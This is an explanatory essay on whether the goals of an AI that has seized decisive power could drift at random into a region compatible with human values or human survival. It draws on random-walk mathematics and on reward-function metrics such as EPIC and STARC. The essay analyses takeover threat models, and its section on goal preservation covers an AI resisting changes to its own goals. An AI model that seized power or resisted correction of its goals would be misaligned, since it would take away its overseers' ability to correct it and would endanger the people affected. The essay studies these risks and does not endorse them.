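# Random drift in an AI's goals, and how many goals would let humans survive

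## What is the argument, and what does it claim?

Goal drift is change over time in what an artificial intelligence (AI) pursues, whether or not anyone intended the change. Writers on AI risk care about it partly because of a scenario in which an AI with goals foreign to human ones gains decisive power, meaning that no person, government or rival system can correct it or stop it from arranging the world as it prefers. Such an AI may last for a very long time, and its goals may change, so someone who has given up on controlling it might still hope that they will change for the better.

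The random-walk argument is a reply to that hope. A random walk is a series of independent random steps with no preferred direction. According to the argument, goals that wander this way will almost never come to match human values, because human values fill a tiny part of the space of possible goals. This may well be right, but it depends on claims about size, distance and direction in a space that nobody has mapped. It also leaves open a more modest hope, that drifting goals might leave humans alive without ever becoming good.

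### Goals and goal space

Economists represent what an agent wants by a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. If u(o) is the number for outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a, the agent picks the action with the largest sum of P(o | a) × u(o) over all outcomes. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave a standard reason for expecting advanced AI to end up roughly like this. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles without ending up better off by its own standards, and other agents can make money from it. A system that can rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such flaws. That incentive may be weak, though, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having incoherent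 preferences, as Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will*.

On a looser definition, a system has a goal if it is merely disposed to steer toward some outcomes. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) uses the word this way for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. An AGI has a goal in this sense if it systematically picks actions that are good for achieving that goal, and any lapses are accidental. This includes systems in which no single component contains the goal. Human values seem to be like that, a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. The difference matters for drift because a system can protect an explicit utility function like any other file, whereas a disposition spread through a whole mind can shift whenever the mind learns something.

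Under either notion, a terminal goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means to something else. The random-walk argument concerns terminal goals, so an AI that stops building one kind of factory because it has found a better way to make paperclips does not count as having drifted. Goal space is the set of all goals an AI could have, together with some way of saying which goals are close to each other.

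### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, in Bostrom's formulation, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. It is the usual reason given for not expecting a very intelligent AI to notice that its goal is pointless and drop it. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which can serve any end. His examples are an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one that only wants to compute decimals of pi forever. He allows some weak constraints, for instance that a very simple system could not hold a very complex goal.

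In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. In the weak form, an agent that pursues paperclips is possible, because making paperclips is a problem that a mind can solve. In the strong form, such an agent also needs no special twist or blind spot. If aliens offered a human a fortune for each paperclip, the human would have no particular trouble working out how to make a great many, and an agent that simply wants paperclips faces the same problem with no added difficulty.

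The orthogonality thesis is about which AIs are possible. It does not imply that most AIs would have strange goals, or that any given way of building them would produce one that does, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that the same design space contains nice AIs. Bostrom compares the whole range of human minds to a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. The random-walk argument needs probabilities, which a list of possibilities does not provide, even though Bostrom's picture makes human values look like a small target. The thesis makes a narrower contribution to the argument. If it is true, intelligence alone will not move a foreign goal toward human values, so any improvement would have to come from some other force or from luck.

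### Two regions

A goal is in the human-values region if a very powerful AI pursuing it would produce a future that humans would endorse on reflection. The goal need not resemble any person's own wishes. For example, the region might include the sole goal of carrying out whatever humanity would decide after long and careful thought.

The survivable region is the set of goals whose pursuit by a very powerful AI would leave humans alive, whether or not the future is good. Assuming that humans would on reflection want to go on existing, it contains the human-values region. It also contains other goals. For example, an AI might want to fill the reachable universe with paperclips but give overriding weight to never killing a human and never letting humanity die out. It could move everyone into sealed habitats, feed them, treat their illnesses, hold their numbers steady and let nobody leave, because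 any extra space they used could hold paperclips. Humans would survive for as long as the AI could arrange it, but hardly anyone would endorse the result.

It is still an open question how much larger the survivable region is than the human-values region. The answer matters from the day the AI gains power, because an AI that kills everyone in its first year can't help them by drifting to human values in its millionth year.

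### The argument in numbered form

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. When the AI gains decisive power, its terminal goals lie outside the human-values region and far from it.
2. Its goals then change by steps with no preferred direction: a step toward human values is no likelier than a step of the same size any other way.
3. The human-values region fills only a tiny part of goal space.
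4. Therefore the AI's goals will almost certainly never enter the human-values region.

Premise 1 depends on the choice of metric, a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of goals, because "far" is meaningless without one. Premise 2 is a claim about how minds change. Testing it means asking whether goal drift is a random walk, a pull toward a fixed point or a process that stops, and whether the drift that researchers have measured in today's AI agents looks random. Premise 3 needs a measure, a rule that assigns a size or probability to every region of goal space. It also depends on how stronger optimization changes which goals are safe, because a slightly wrong goal may be harmless in a weak optimizer but ruinous in a strong one.

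Whether the conclusion follows from the premises depends on how likely a random walk is to reach a small region in the time it has, which is a question in probability theory. The word "never" makes the conclusion stronger than it may look, because it means that the AI's goals stay outside the region at every date, not just at a given one. That claim becomes harder to sustain the longer the drift goes on.

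Replacing "human-values" with "survivable" throughout gives a second argument with the same form but much less certain premises. Whether it holds depends on how much concern for humans would keep them alive, whether an indifferent AI would have other reasons to spare them, and whether goals close to human values are safer than indifferent ones. An AI's first goals might even lie inside the survivable region already, in which case drift would endanger people the AI had so far left alone.

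### Where the argument comes from

The main source is *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky claimed that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals.) He supported this with examples of minds that have almost all human values. One lacks only boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, so it replays a single optimized experience until the end of time. Another wants the feelings humans enjoy but does not care whether they refer to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third values everything humans value except conscious experience, and fills the universe with achievements that nobody is there to enjoy.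 He argued that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one can leave the future almost worthless.

Yudkowsky's argument connects to drift through his explanation of why lost values would not return. Valuable things come about because some goal system that values them acts to produce them. Changing for the better requires a criterion of what counts as better, and he held that this criterion exists only in human brains. Once the physical embodiment of human values is gone, nothing remains that would want to restore it. This restates premise 2, that no force pulls a mind without human values toward them. Premise 3 also appears in his argument, in reasoning he summed up as "big space, small target".

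The essay gives only limited support to the random-walk argument. Yudkowsky described it as the conclusion of a long series of earlier posts and said that a full defence would take more than a day to write, so it mostly states a view rather than proving it. He refers to the "vast majority" of possible utility maximizers without giving a rule for counting goals. He also made the claim about human brains before AI systems learned from enormous quantities of human writing. Such systems carry a good deal of information about what people value. The orthogonality thesis implies that a system can have this information without being motivated by it, but the criterion of improvement no longer exists only in brains.

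Dearnaley's *What's Your P(weird)?* describes a random walk more explicitly, but the values that drift are human ones. It assumes that people have built superintelligent AI that wants whatever humans want. Technology such as genetic engineering then makes human wants easy to alter, and the AI is so involved in human life that it helps shape the wants it serves. Dearnaley compares this to fixing a weathervane to the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to drive wherever the vane points. Such a feedback loop could settle down, run away in one direction, oscillate, or vary like weather within a stable climate, but his hunch is that it would wander at random. He estimates from the information in human values that they form a space of roughly a billion dimensions, so a random walk through it would never meaningfully return to where it began, though it would probably reach a strong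 attractor eventually and lock in there. Most people alive at the time could support each step. He puts the chance of such an outcome at about 50%.

Dearnaley's walk starts inside the region of human values and leaves it, whereas the random-walk argument concerns whether a walk that starts outside would enter. The same geometry would make leaving easy and entering hard. However, Dearnaley offers his walk as a guess and does not derive it from a model of how values change. A reader who replied to him found it hard to see what would keep values mutating. If people revise their values only when they find inconsistencies or come under outside pressure, the reader argued, revision ends when those causes run out, leaving a fixed set of values.

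### Why the goals might not drift at all

A capable AI has a strong reason to keep its terminal goals unchanged. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) listed protecting one's own utility function among the tendencies that advanced AI will show unless its designers counteract them. In his talk, he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious suggestion turned it into an agent that burns books, it would spend its future working against everything it now wants, so it has a reason to guard against the change. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity. He thinks it is more basic for software than survival, because if a program can copy itself, it doesn't matter which copy continues, as long as that copy has the same goals. Yudkowsky gives the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees the murders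 and objects to them now.

The reasoning contains an assumption that *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) made explicit. The paper concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent both anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that failed the first condition could change its goals by accident. An agent that judged the future by whatever utility function it would have then would gain by switching to a goal that is trivial to satisfy. A trained AI is not guaranteed to meet both conditions, although it is more likely to meet the first if it is better at planning.

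The case for goal preservation has held up fairly well within its scope. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts much of what others have claimed about the instrumental goals that nearly all agents would share. His analysis finds no bias toward self-preservation, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports, but it still finds a bias toward preserving one's desires.

There are known exceptions. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate. It might delete part of its utility function to save storage if that part is unlikely to matter. Or it might change its goals because of other agents, for example by adopting a sincere desire for revenge as a deterrent. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximizer whose source code a stronger intelligence can read. When the stronger intelligence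 orders it to care about ecosystems instead, it obeys because obeying leads to more paperclips than refusing. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller et al., 2020) collects further cases in which an AI would change its own goals. Changes made because of other agents are not random, since the other agent's wishes or threats determine the new goal. They also require another agent whose wishes or threats matter to the AI, and an AI with decisive power would encounter few of those unless it met aliens.

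Finnveden and his co-authors point to digital error correction as a way to keep an AI's goals from decaying in storage. Without such protection, a motive to preserve those goals would matter little. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, then a majority of three is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 and a majority of five about once in 100,000. The risk falls exponentially with the number of copies, and better codes achieve the same protection with less storage. Computation can be protected similarly by running each part several times on different hardware and passing on the most common result. For a computation of w steps, the total work then grows in proportion to w log w, which remains feasible even for huge w. These methods require discrete data, as in ordinary digital computers, and independent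 errors. The copies therefore have to be far apart, since no code can protect data from a meteor that hits the only computer.

If an AI preserved its goals, premise 2 would be false, but the pessimistic conclusion would still hold, because a foreign goal that never changes never enters the human-values region. Goal preservation helps humans only if the preserved goal already lies in the survivable region.

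### Why they might drift anyway

Error correction guarantees that a system stores its data and runs its program correctly, but Finnveden and colleagues stress that it does not protect against changes that come from running the program correctly. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning facts and adjusting its rules of thumb, and if its goals are not cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, some of that learning may change them. People's goals drift in this way, and also with age, hunger and social pressure. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that evolution kept those mechanisms because they were useful to our ancestors. If so, an AI's designers could leave many of them out.

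An AI's goals can also drift because its concepts change. A goal about "humans" or "paperclips" depends on the AI's idea of what those are, and if the AI revises its picture of the world deeply enough, the old idea may no longer clearly refer to anything. The AI must then decide what its goal now means, and the goal may not determine the answer.

Self-modification is another possible source of drift. Omohundro warned that an AI improving its own code could subtly change its goals and from then on behave badly, judged by its present goals. He expected such systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves, but care may not be enough for an AI that does not fully understand how its own goals are encoded. When it builds a more capable successor, it faces a version of its human developers' problem, which is how to make a new mind want what its maker wants.

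These causes differ in how well they fit premise 2. Copying errors are the closest to random steps, but they are also the cause that engineering can come closest to eliminating. Learning depends on facts about the world, so it may push many systems the same way. Finnveden and colleagues allow that sufficiently reflective institutions might converge on similar behaviour from very different starting points if, for example, some form of moral realism is true. Their drift would then have a direction, though not necessarily one that present-day humans would like.

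They also propose correcting effectively random drift by having many AI systems with slightly different histories judge each question independently, and going with the majority. They think it more likely than not that an institution could remove nearly all the internal drift it wanted to remove. They consider only institutions that people set up after solving a modest version of the alignment problem, not the world after an AI takeover. An AI that had taken power would have the same tools and a similar motive, so the remedy would probably work for it too, at least if it understood its own goals well enough to test its copies against them. Voting cancels out independent errors, but it doesn't correct a shift that all the copies share because they have learned from the same world.

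## How likely is a random walk to reach a small region?

Suppose that no such safeguard works and an AI's goals wander at random. Suppose also that d numbers specify each goal, so that a goal is a point in d-dimensional space, and that the distance between two goals is the ordinary straight-line distance. Real goals may not have such coordinates. If they do, the random-walk argument becomes a problem that mathematicians have already solved, and their solution shows that the argument holds for some small regions but not for others.

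### Pólya's theorem

In 1921 the mathematician George Pólya asked whether a random walker on an infinite grid is certain to return to its starting point. At each step the walker moves to one of the neighbouring points, each with equal probability. It has two neighbours on a line, four on a square grid, six in a three-dimensional lattice, and 2d in d dimensions. A walk is called recurrent if the walker is certain to return, and transient if there is some chance that it never does. *Pólya's Random Walk Theorem* (Novak, 2013) states the result in modern terms. The walk is recurrent in one and two dimensions and transient in three or more.

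One proof works by counting the walker's visits to its starting point. *Random walks and electric networks* (Doyle and Snell, 2000) gives it in full. Let u be the chance that the walker ever returns to its start. After each return the walk begins afresh, so the expected number of visits, counting the initial one, is 1 + u + u² + …, which equals 1/(1 − u). This number is infinite exactly when return is certain. It also equals the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the walker is at its start on that step. After 2n steps that chance is about 1/√(πn) in one dimension, about 1/(πn) in two, and at most a constant times 1/n^(3/2) in three. The sum over all n is therefore infinite in one and two dimensions but finite in three, where the exact chances add up to about 1.516 expected visits, which gives a 34% chance of ever returning.

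The random-walk argument is about reaching a new place rather than returning to the start, but a recurrent walk does both. Each time the walker leaves its start, it has the same positive chance of hitting a given target before it returns. Because it returns infinitely many times, it eventually visits every point of the grid. In three or more dimensions, the walker may return only finitely many times and never hit the target.

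### The chance of hitting a ball

A single grid point is a poor model of a region, and a goal need not change in steps of one size. Brownian motion, the path of a particle under endless tiny random pushes, avoids both problems. Mörters explains in *Sample path properties of Brownian motion* why it can stand in for so many random walks. At large enough scales, the behavior of a walk whose steps have finite variance depends only on the average of those steps and their covariance, which records how large they are in each direction and how movements in different directions are related. One calculation therefore covers a wide class of walks.

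Let the target be a ball of radius r, and let the motion start at a distance R from its centre, outside the ball. *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (2007) finds the chance of ever hitting the ball by adding a much larger sphere around it, of radius L, and asking which of the two the motion meets first. The calculation is easiest to follow as a fair game, a device that Doyle and Snell use for walks on a grid. Pay the walker 1/D^(d−2) when it stops at a distance D from the centre. In three or more dimensions this amount neither rises nor falls on average as the walker moves, so its expected value at the end equals its value at the start. If p is the chance of meeting the ball first, then

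1/R^(d−2) = p × 1/r^(d−2) + (1 − p) × 1/L^(d−2).

As L grows, the last term vanishes, which leaves

p = (r/R)^(d−2).

*Brownian Hitting to Spheres* (2023) uses the same formula and adds that p is 1 for a motion that starts inside the ball. The fair payment is the logarithm of D in two dimensions and D in one dimension. In both cases, the same steps give a chance that rises to 1 as L grows, which agrees with Pólya's theorem.

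If the motion starts two radii from the region's centre, so that r/R is one half, its chance of reaching the region is one half in three dimensions, about 0.4% in ten, and about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ in a hundred. Starting closer raises the chance, but with more dimensions the start must be closer to give the same chance.

| Dimensions | r/R = 0.5 | r/R = 0.9 | r/R = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | certain | certain | certain |
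| 3 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 43% | 92% |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.003% | 37% |

In a hundred dimensions, a random walk must start within 0.7% of a radius from the ball's surface to have an even chance of hitting it. Dearnaley guessed that human values form a space of about a billion dimensions. In that space, if a walk starts 1% of a radius outside the ball, its probability of hitting the ball has more than four million zeros after the decimal point.

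Extra dimensions make a random walk less likely to reach the ball because they add sideways directions. From any point outside the ball, only one line runs through the centre, and every other independent direction is sideways. A sideways step leaves the walker slightly farther from the centre. A walk on a line has no sideways directions, but a walk in a hundred dimensions has 99, and their combined outward effect usually outweighs any chance movement toward the centre.

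In d dimensions, a ball of radius r fills a share (r/R)^d of the ball of radius R that has the same center and reaches the starting point. The chance that the walk ever hits the smaller ball is that share multiplied by (R/r)². If the walk starts two radii from the center, the multiplier is only 4. So if the human-values region is a ball in many dimensions, and the AI starts well outside it, the region's tiny volume does imply a tiny chance of ever entering it, as the random-walk argument requires.

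### Why shape matters as much as size

An exercise in Doyle and Snell shows that a walker in three dimensions is certain to hit a given line, such as the one where x = 2 and z = 0, even though it may never hit a given point. Since y can take any value on that line, only the walker's movements in x and z matter, and those form a two-dimensional walk, which is recurrent.

The same reasoning applies to a region that constrains only k of the d coordinates, because the motion in those k coordinates is Brownian motion in k dimensions. If the region is a ball in those coordinates, the walk is certain to hit it eventually when k is 1 or 2. When k is at least 3, the chance of ever hitting it is (r/R)^(k−2), with R now measured in the k coordinates alone. The chance does not depend on d, so even in a goal space of a billion dimensions, the walk is certain to eventually reach such a region if it constrains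 only one coordinate.

A ball-shaped target lets small errors on most coordinates make up for a large error on one. A stricter target would require each of the k coordinates to be within some tolerance w of its ideal value, which makes the region a box. If the walk starts a distance a from the ideal on every coordinate, it starts a√k from the centre of the box, and the box fits inside a ball of radius w√k. The chance of hitting the box is therefore at most (w/a)^(k−2). If an AI starts twice as far off as the tolerance on each of a hundred coordinates, this chance is at most 3 × 10⁻³⁰, the same bound as before.

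These results show that a region's small volume doesn't imply a small chance of entry. The walk is certain to cross an infinitely thin sheet that fixes one coordinate exactly, even though the sheet has no volume, but it will almost certainly miss a ball in a hundred dimensions, which does have volume. Whether Brownian motion can hit a region depends instead on the region's capacity, a notion from the theory of electricity. If one unit of charge is spread over the region so that it repels itself as little as possible, the capacity is high when the energy of this repulsion is low. By a theorem of Kakutani, which Mörters proves, Brownian motion has some chance of hitting a closed region if and only if the region's capacity is above zero. A single point has zero capacity in two or more dimensions, so the motion never hits it. Mörters also gives a sharper result from 1995, by Benjamini, Pemantle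 and Peres, in which a version of capacity adjusted for the starting point gives the chance of a hit to within a factor of two.

Premise 3 of the random-walk argument, that the human-values region fills only a tiny part of goal space, is therefore too weak. For the argument to work, the region must also be small in many directions at once.

### How long the walk takes

The walker is certain to arrive, but the expected wait is infinite. For a walker starting at point x on a line, Doyle and Snell give x(N − x) as the average number of steps to reach either 0 or some higher point N. This average grows without limit as N moves farther away, and a walker who must reach 0 alone waits at least as long. Typical waits are finite, but a small share of walks wander so far from 0 that they make the average infinite.

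The spread of waiting times follows from a result Mörters proves for Brownian motion on a line. The chance that the motion has reached a point at distance a by time t equals the chance that it is more than a from its start, in either direction, at time t. For a target 100 step-lengths away, half of all walks arrive within about 22,000 steps, 90% within about 630,000, and 99% within about 64 million. In two dimensions, the slowest walks take even longer. A motion that starts two radii from the centre of a disc is certain to hit it eventually, but has a 5% chance of straying a million radii away first.

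The chance of reaching a region also depends on how long the walk lasts. *Heating up decision boundaries* (2021) points out that the chance of hitting even a large, nearby object becomes arbitrarily small if the motion stops soon enough. The formula for the ball assumes unlimited time, so for any AI with a finite future it gives an upper limit on the probability. Nobody knows how much calendar time one step of goal drift would take, or how large the step would be compared with the distance to human values.

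### The two regions compared

Yudkowsky's examples of minds that lack a single human value suggest that the human-values region constrains many coordinates. If losing any one of these values is ruinous, a goal has to be right on all of those coordinates at the same time. If there are a hundred of them and the AI starts well outside the tolerance on most, the random walk practically never reaches the region, and the argument's claim holds.

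A random walk might be much more likely to reach the survivable region than to reach human values. If a powerful AI leaves humans alive whenever it gives their survival more than some minimum weight, whatever else it wants, then the region constrains only one coordinate, and only from one side. It includes goals that are wrong about boredom, art, friendship and everything else, as long as that weight is high enough. Under this assumption, the same random walk that almost never reaches human values is certain to enter the survivable region eventually, however many dimensions goal space has.

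The advantage shrinks quickly if sparing humans takes more than this. With two constrained coordinates, the AI is still certain to enter the region eventually, though it may take a very long time. With five, an AI that starts two radii from the centre has a one in eight chance of ever entering, and with ten the chance is one in 250. An AI might have to value human survival, have a correct idea of what a human is, count harm it causes by neglect as well as by attack, and hold all this firmly enough to resist competing goals. If each requirement is a separate coordinate, we can hope that drift will save people only if there are very few of them.

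Even with very few constraints, the walk reaches the survivable region only eventually. An AI that starts outside the region and enters it after 22,000 steps has had goals fatal to humans until then, and reaching the region would not bring back anyone who had died. The walk can also leave the region as easily as it entered, and how long it stays is a separate question. The number of constraints may matter more for where the AI starts. If each coordinate of its initial goals independently had a 50% chance of being right, the goals would satisfy one constraint half the time but all of a hundred constraints only about once in 10³⁰.

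### What the result assumes

This result shows how a random walk would behave in a certain kind of space. It gives no evidence that an AI's goals occupy such a space or move through it in this way. The result depends mostly on three assumptions.

The walk takes steps of equal average size in all directions, with no bias toward any. Pólya's division still holds if the sizes are unequal. Chung and Fuchs proved in 1951 that a random walk in three or more dimensions is transient unless it stays within a space of fewer dimensions, a theorem restated in *Convex hulls of planar random walks* (2017). But unequal sizes do change the probability of reaching the target. If an AI's goals drift quickly on two coordinates and hardly at all on the other 98, the outcome depends on whether the 98 slow coordinates start out right. If they do, the walk behaves for a long time like one in two dimensions and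 will probably hit the target, but any slow coordinates that start out wrong may never become right.

A bias matters much more than unequal steps, even in one dimension. Doyle and Snell consider a walker who steps away from the target with probability p and toward it with probability q. If p is larger than q, the chance of ever reaching a target x steps away is (q/p)^x. With p at 51% and the target 100 steps away, that chance is about 1.8%, whereas an unbiased walker is certain to arrive eventually but takes infinitely many steps on average. With the same small bias toward the target, the walker is certain to arrive and takes 5,000 steps on average.

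The claim that drifting goals will almost certainly never match human values also depends on the space having no edges. If each coordinate can vary only within limits, a random walk can't escape to infinity and will eventually visit every region it can reach, however many dimensions there are. The claim is then false as stated, although matches can still be very rare. Suppose each of a hundred coordinates has ten possible values, five of them acceptable, and a step that would cross an edge leaves the goal where it is. Over the long run the walk spends equal time at every point, so it satisfies any single requirement half the time but all hundred for about one step in 10³⁰.

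Finally, the random walk has a fixed number of dimensions, but an AI that forms new concepts may come to care about new things, which adds coordinates to its goal space. A new coordinate makes a region harder to reach only if the region constrains it. For example, if an AI learns to create new kinds of conscious mind, whether humans would endorse the future may depend on how the AI treats those minds, but whether humans survive may not. Adding such coordinates would make the human-values region even harder to reach, but might leave the survivable region as easy to reach as before.

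## What does it mean for two goals to be close?

The results on random walks assume straight-line distance between goals, but two goals that are very close under one reasonable metric can be as far apart as possible under another. Whether a region counts as tiny also depends on the measure used.

For example, a heating system might have the goal of keeping a house as close to 20°C as possible. Its utility function would be u(T) = −(T − 20)², where T is the temperature. Negating this function gives a second goal, (T − 20)², and a system that pursues it makes the house as hot or as cold as it can. One can compare the two goals by the network weights that encode them, the rewards they assign, the outcomes they lead to, or the length of their descriptions.

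### Network weights

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by multiplying and adding, and its weights are the stored numbers it multiplies by. The simplest distance between two networks of the same design is the straight-line distance between their lists of weights. This is a natural choice for studying drift because training and copying errors both change the weights.

The distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to how close their goals are. Suppose the last layer of a network outputs u(T). Reversing the sign of every weight in that layer negates the goal. In many common designs, one can also divide the last layer's weights by a thousand and multiply the previous layer's by a thousand without changing any output. Reversing the signs then moves the weights only a thousandth as far but still produces the opposite goal. Conversely, swapping two units within a layer, along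 with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing the network's behaviour.

Trained networks show a similar mismatch. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on new data. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on other data. Yet their weights were usually close to those of normally trained networks that worked well. A bad network can be nearby without most directions leading to it, so experiments are needed to find out how often a random change of weights would produce one.

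### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by giving it numerical rewards, a goal is a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent prefers policies with a higher expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a number γ below 1.

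Straight-line distance works badly here too, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows. It puts the functions R and 1000R far apart, although they rank all policies the same way, and puts R/1000 close to −R/1000, which reverses the ranking. A useful distance should ignore any difference that leaves the ranking unchanged.

Scale is one such difference. Another is potential shaping, which gives every state a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. After discounting, the amount subtracted on leaving a state cancels the amount added on entering it. Over an endless run, this leaves only the score of the starting state, which no policy can change.

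Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step is to replace each reward function with a standard version, which is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

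Here E is the average over random states S and S′ and random actions A. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a broad sample of possible steps. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect correlation and about 0.71 for no correlation. Negating a reward function also negates its standard version, so a goal and its opposite have ρ = −1 and are at the maximum distance of 1. Gleave and colleagues proved that if an agent perfectly optimizes the wrong reward function, the reward it loses under the right one is at most a fixed multiple of the EPIC distance between the two. The multiple is larger if the sample gives little weight to the steps that agents take.

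STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), from Skalse and colleagues, also removes differences in how reward is split among an action's possible next states when the expected reward is the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. Two reward functions that differ only in this way rank all policies identically, but their EPIC distance can be arbitrarily close to 1. After standardising for this and for shaping, STARC scales every function to length one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version in which the distance is half the straight-line distance between the scaled functions. This distance is 0 exactly when two goals rank all policies the same way, and 1 exactly when they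 rank them in opposite order.

The case for STARC is that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from pursuing one goal in place of another. Let d be the STARC distance between two goals, and let the range of the first goal be the gap between the best and worst scores that any policy achieves on it. If an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as well as the old one on the second goal, its score on the first goal falls by at most U × d × range. For some such switch, it falls by at least L × d × range. U and L are positive constants for the environment. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a guarantee that pursuing one goal in place of the other does little harm. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The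 correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC metric and 0.778 for EPIC.

The theorems assume a known environment with finitely many states and actions, which is very different from an AI reshaping the world. If they carry over, they change the random-walk argument somewhat, because the scaled reward functions lie on a sphere. A sphere is bounded, so an unbiased random walk on it would eventually enter every region of positive size. This could still take an extremely long time, since even the test environments, with 32 states and 4 actions, give a space of 96 dimensions before scaling.

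The upper bound implies that a goal that would ruin the future if pursued can't have a very small STARC distance from human values, even if it looks almost identical to them on paper. This would apply to Yudkowsky's example of a goal that lacks only boredom, if pursuing it would have that result.

### Outcomes

Whether a goal falls in the human-values region or the survivable region depends on the world it leads to, so one could compare goals by those worlds. For the heating system, the distance could be the difference in final temperature. Changing the target from 20°C to 21°C then moves the goal by one degree, while negating the goal moves it as far as the equipment allows.

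*Formalizing the fragility of values* draws the same contrast for human values. If a smooth, bowl-shaped function represents them, a small change in its parameters shifts the best outcome only slightly, but putting a minus sign in front of it gives the worst outcome the optimizer can reach. The essay holds that a sizeable share of approximate versions of human values would end in catastrophe under strong optimization and another sizeable share would turn out well, but it does not estimate either share.

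This distance depends on what the agent can do. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both goals lead to A as long as the agent can reach it. If the agent can't reach A, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state. In an environment where actions have no effect, all goals lead to the same outcome, so even a goal and its negation are at distance zero.

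Two goals can also lead to completely different outcomes that differ little in value. Suppose an AI values each oak at 1.00 and each pine at 0.99, so it covers the land with oaks. If the two values were swapped, it would cover the land with pines instead. Under either goal, the world the other goal leads to is only 1% worse than the best one, so the STARC distance is small even though every tree is different. Whether the two worlds count as far apart depends on whose values one uses to compare them.

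### Description length

The fourth approach describes each goal with a string of 0s and 1s, in a language where no complete description is the beginning of another. If someone writes a description by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular string of K bits comes up with probability 2^(−K). A goal whose shortest description has K bits therefore gets a weight of about 2^(−K). This gives a measure rather than a metric, but the descriptions also suggest a metric, which is the number of bits one must change to turn one description into another.

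The number of changed bits reveals almost nothing about the consequences of a change in goal. On that metric, the heating system's goal and its negation can be nearest neighbours. If the language uses one bit for the sign, they differ only in that bit, and their descriptions are equally long, so they get equal weight. *Formalizing the fragility of values* also calls the sign flip "essentially a one-bit change". Raising the target temperature from 20°C to 21°C changes one bit too, from 10100 to 10101 in binary. Changing the first digit of 10100 instead gives 00100, a target of 4°C.

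A goal's weight also depends on the language used to describe it. A goal may be short in one language and long in another that lacks the right words. If a translator between the two languages takes 100 bits, the goal's weight can differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

### Picking a goal at random

If there are infinitely many goals, one for each description, they cannot all be equally likely, even though equal weights may seem fairer. If each goal had a probability above zero, the probabilities would add up to infinity, and if each had probability zero, they would add up to zero, but they have to add up to 1. Replacing the descriptions with continuous coordinates does not help, because an endless line can be cut into infinitely many intervals of equal length, which would all need the same probability.

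If goal space is unlimited, premise 3 of the random-walk argument, that the human-values region fills only a tiny part of that space, is trivially true. Any ball of finite size would fill a zero share of the space, even one a billion times as wide as the human-values region.

A limited space can have a uniform distribution, but which distribution counts as uniform depends on how one describes the space. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed this with a puzzle about a circle, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies the puzzle to AI goals. Suppose one draws an equilateral triangle inside the circle with its corners on the edge, and then a random chord, a straight line across the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one picks the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks two random points on the edge and joins them, 1/2 if one picks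 a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of points, and all three fit the description "a random chord."

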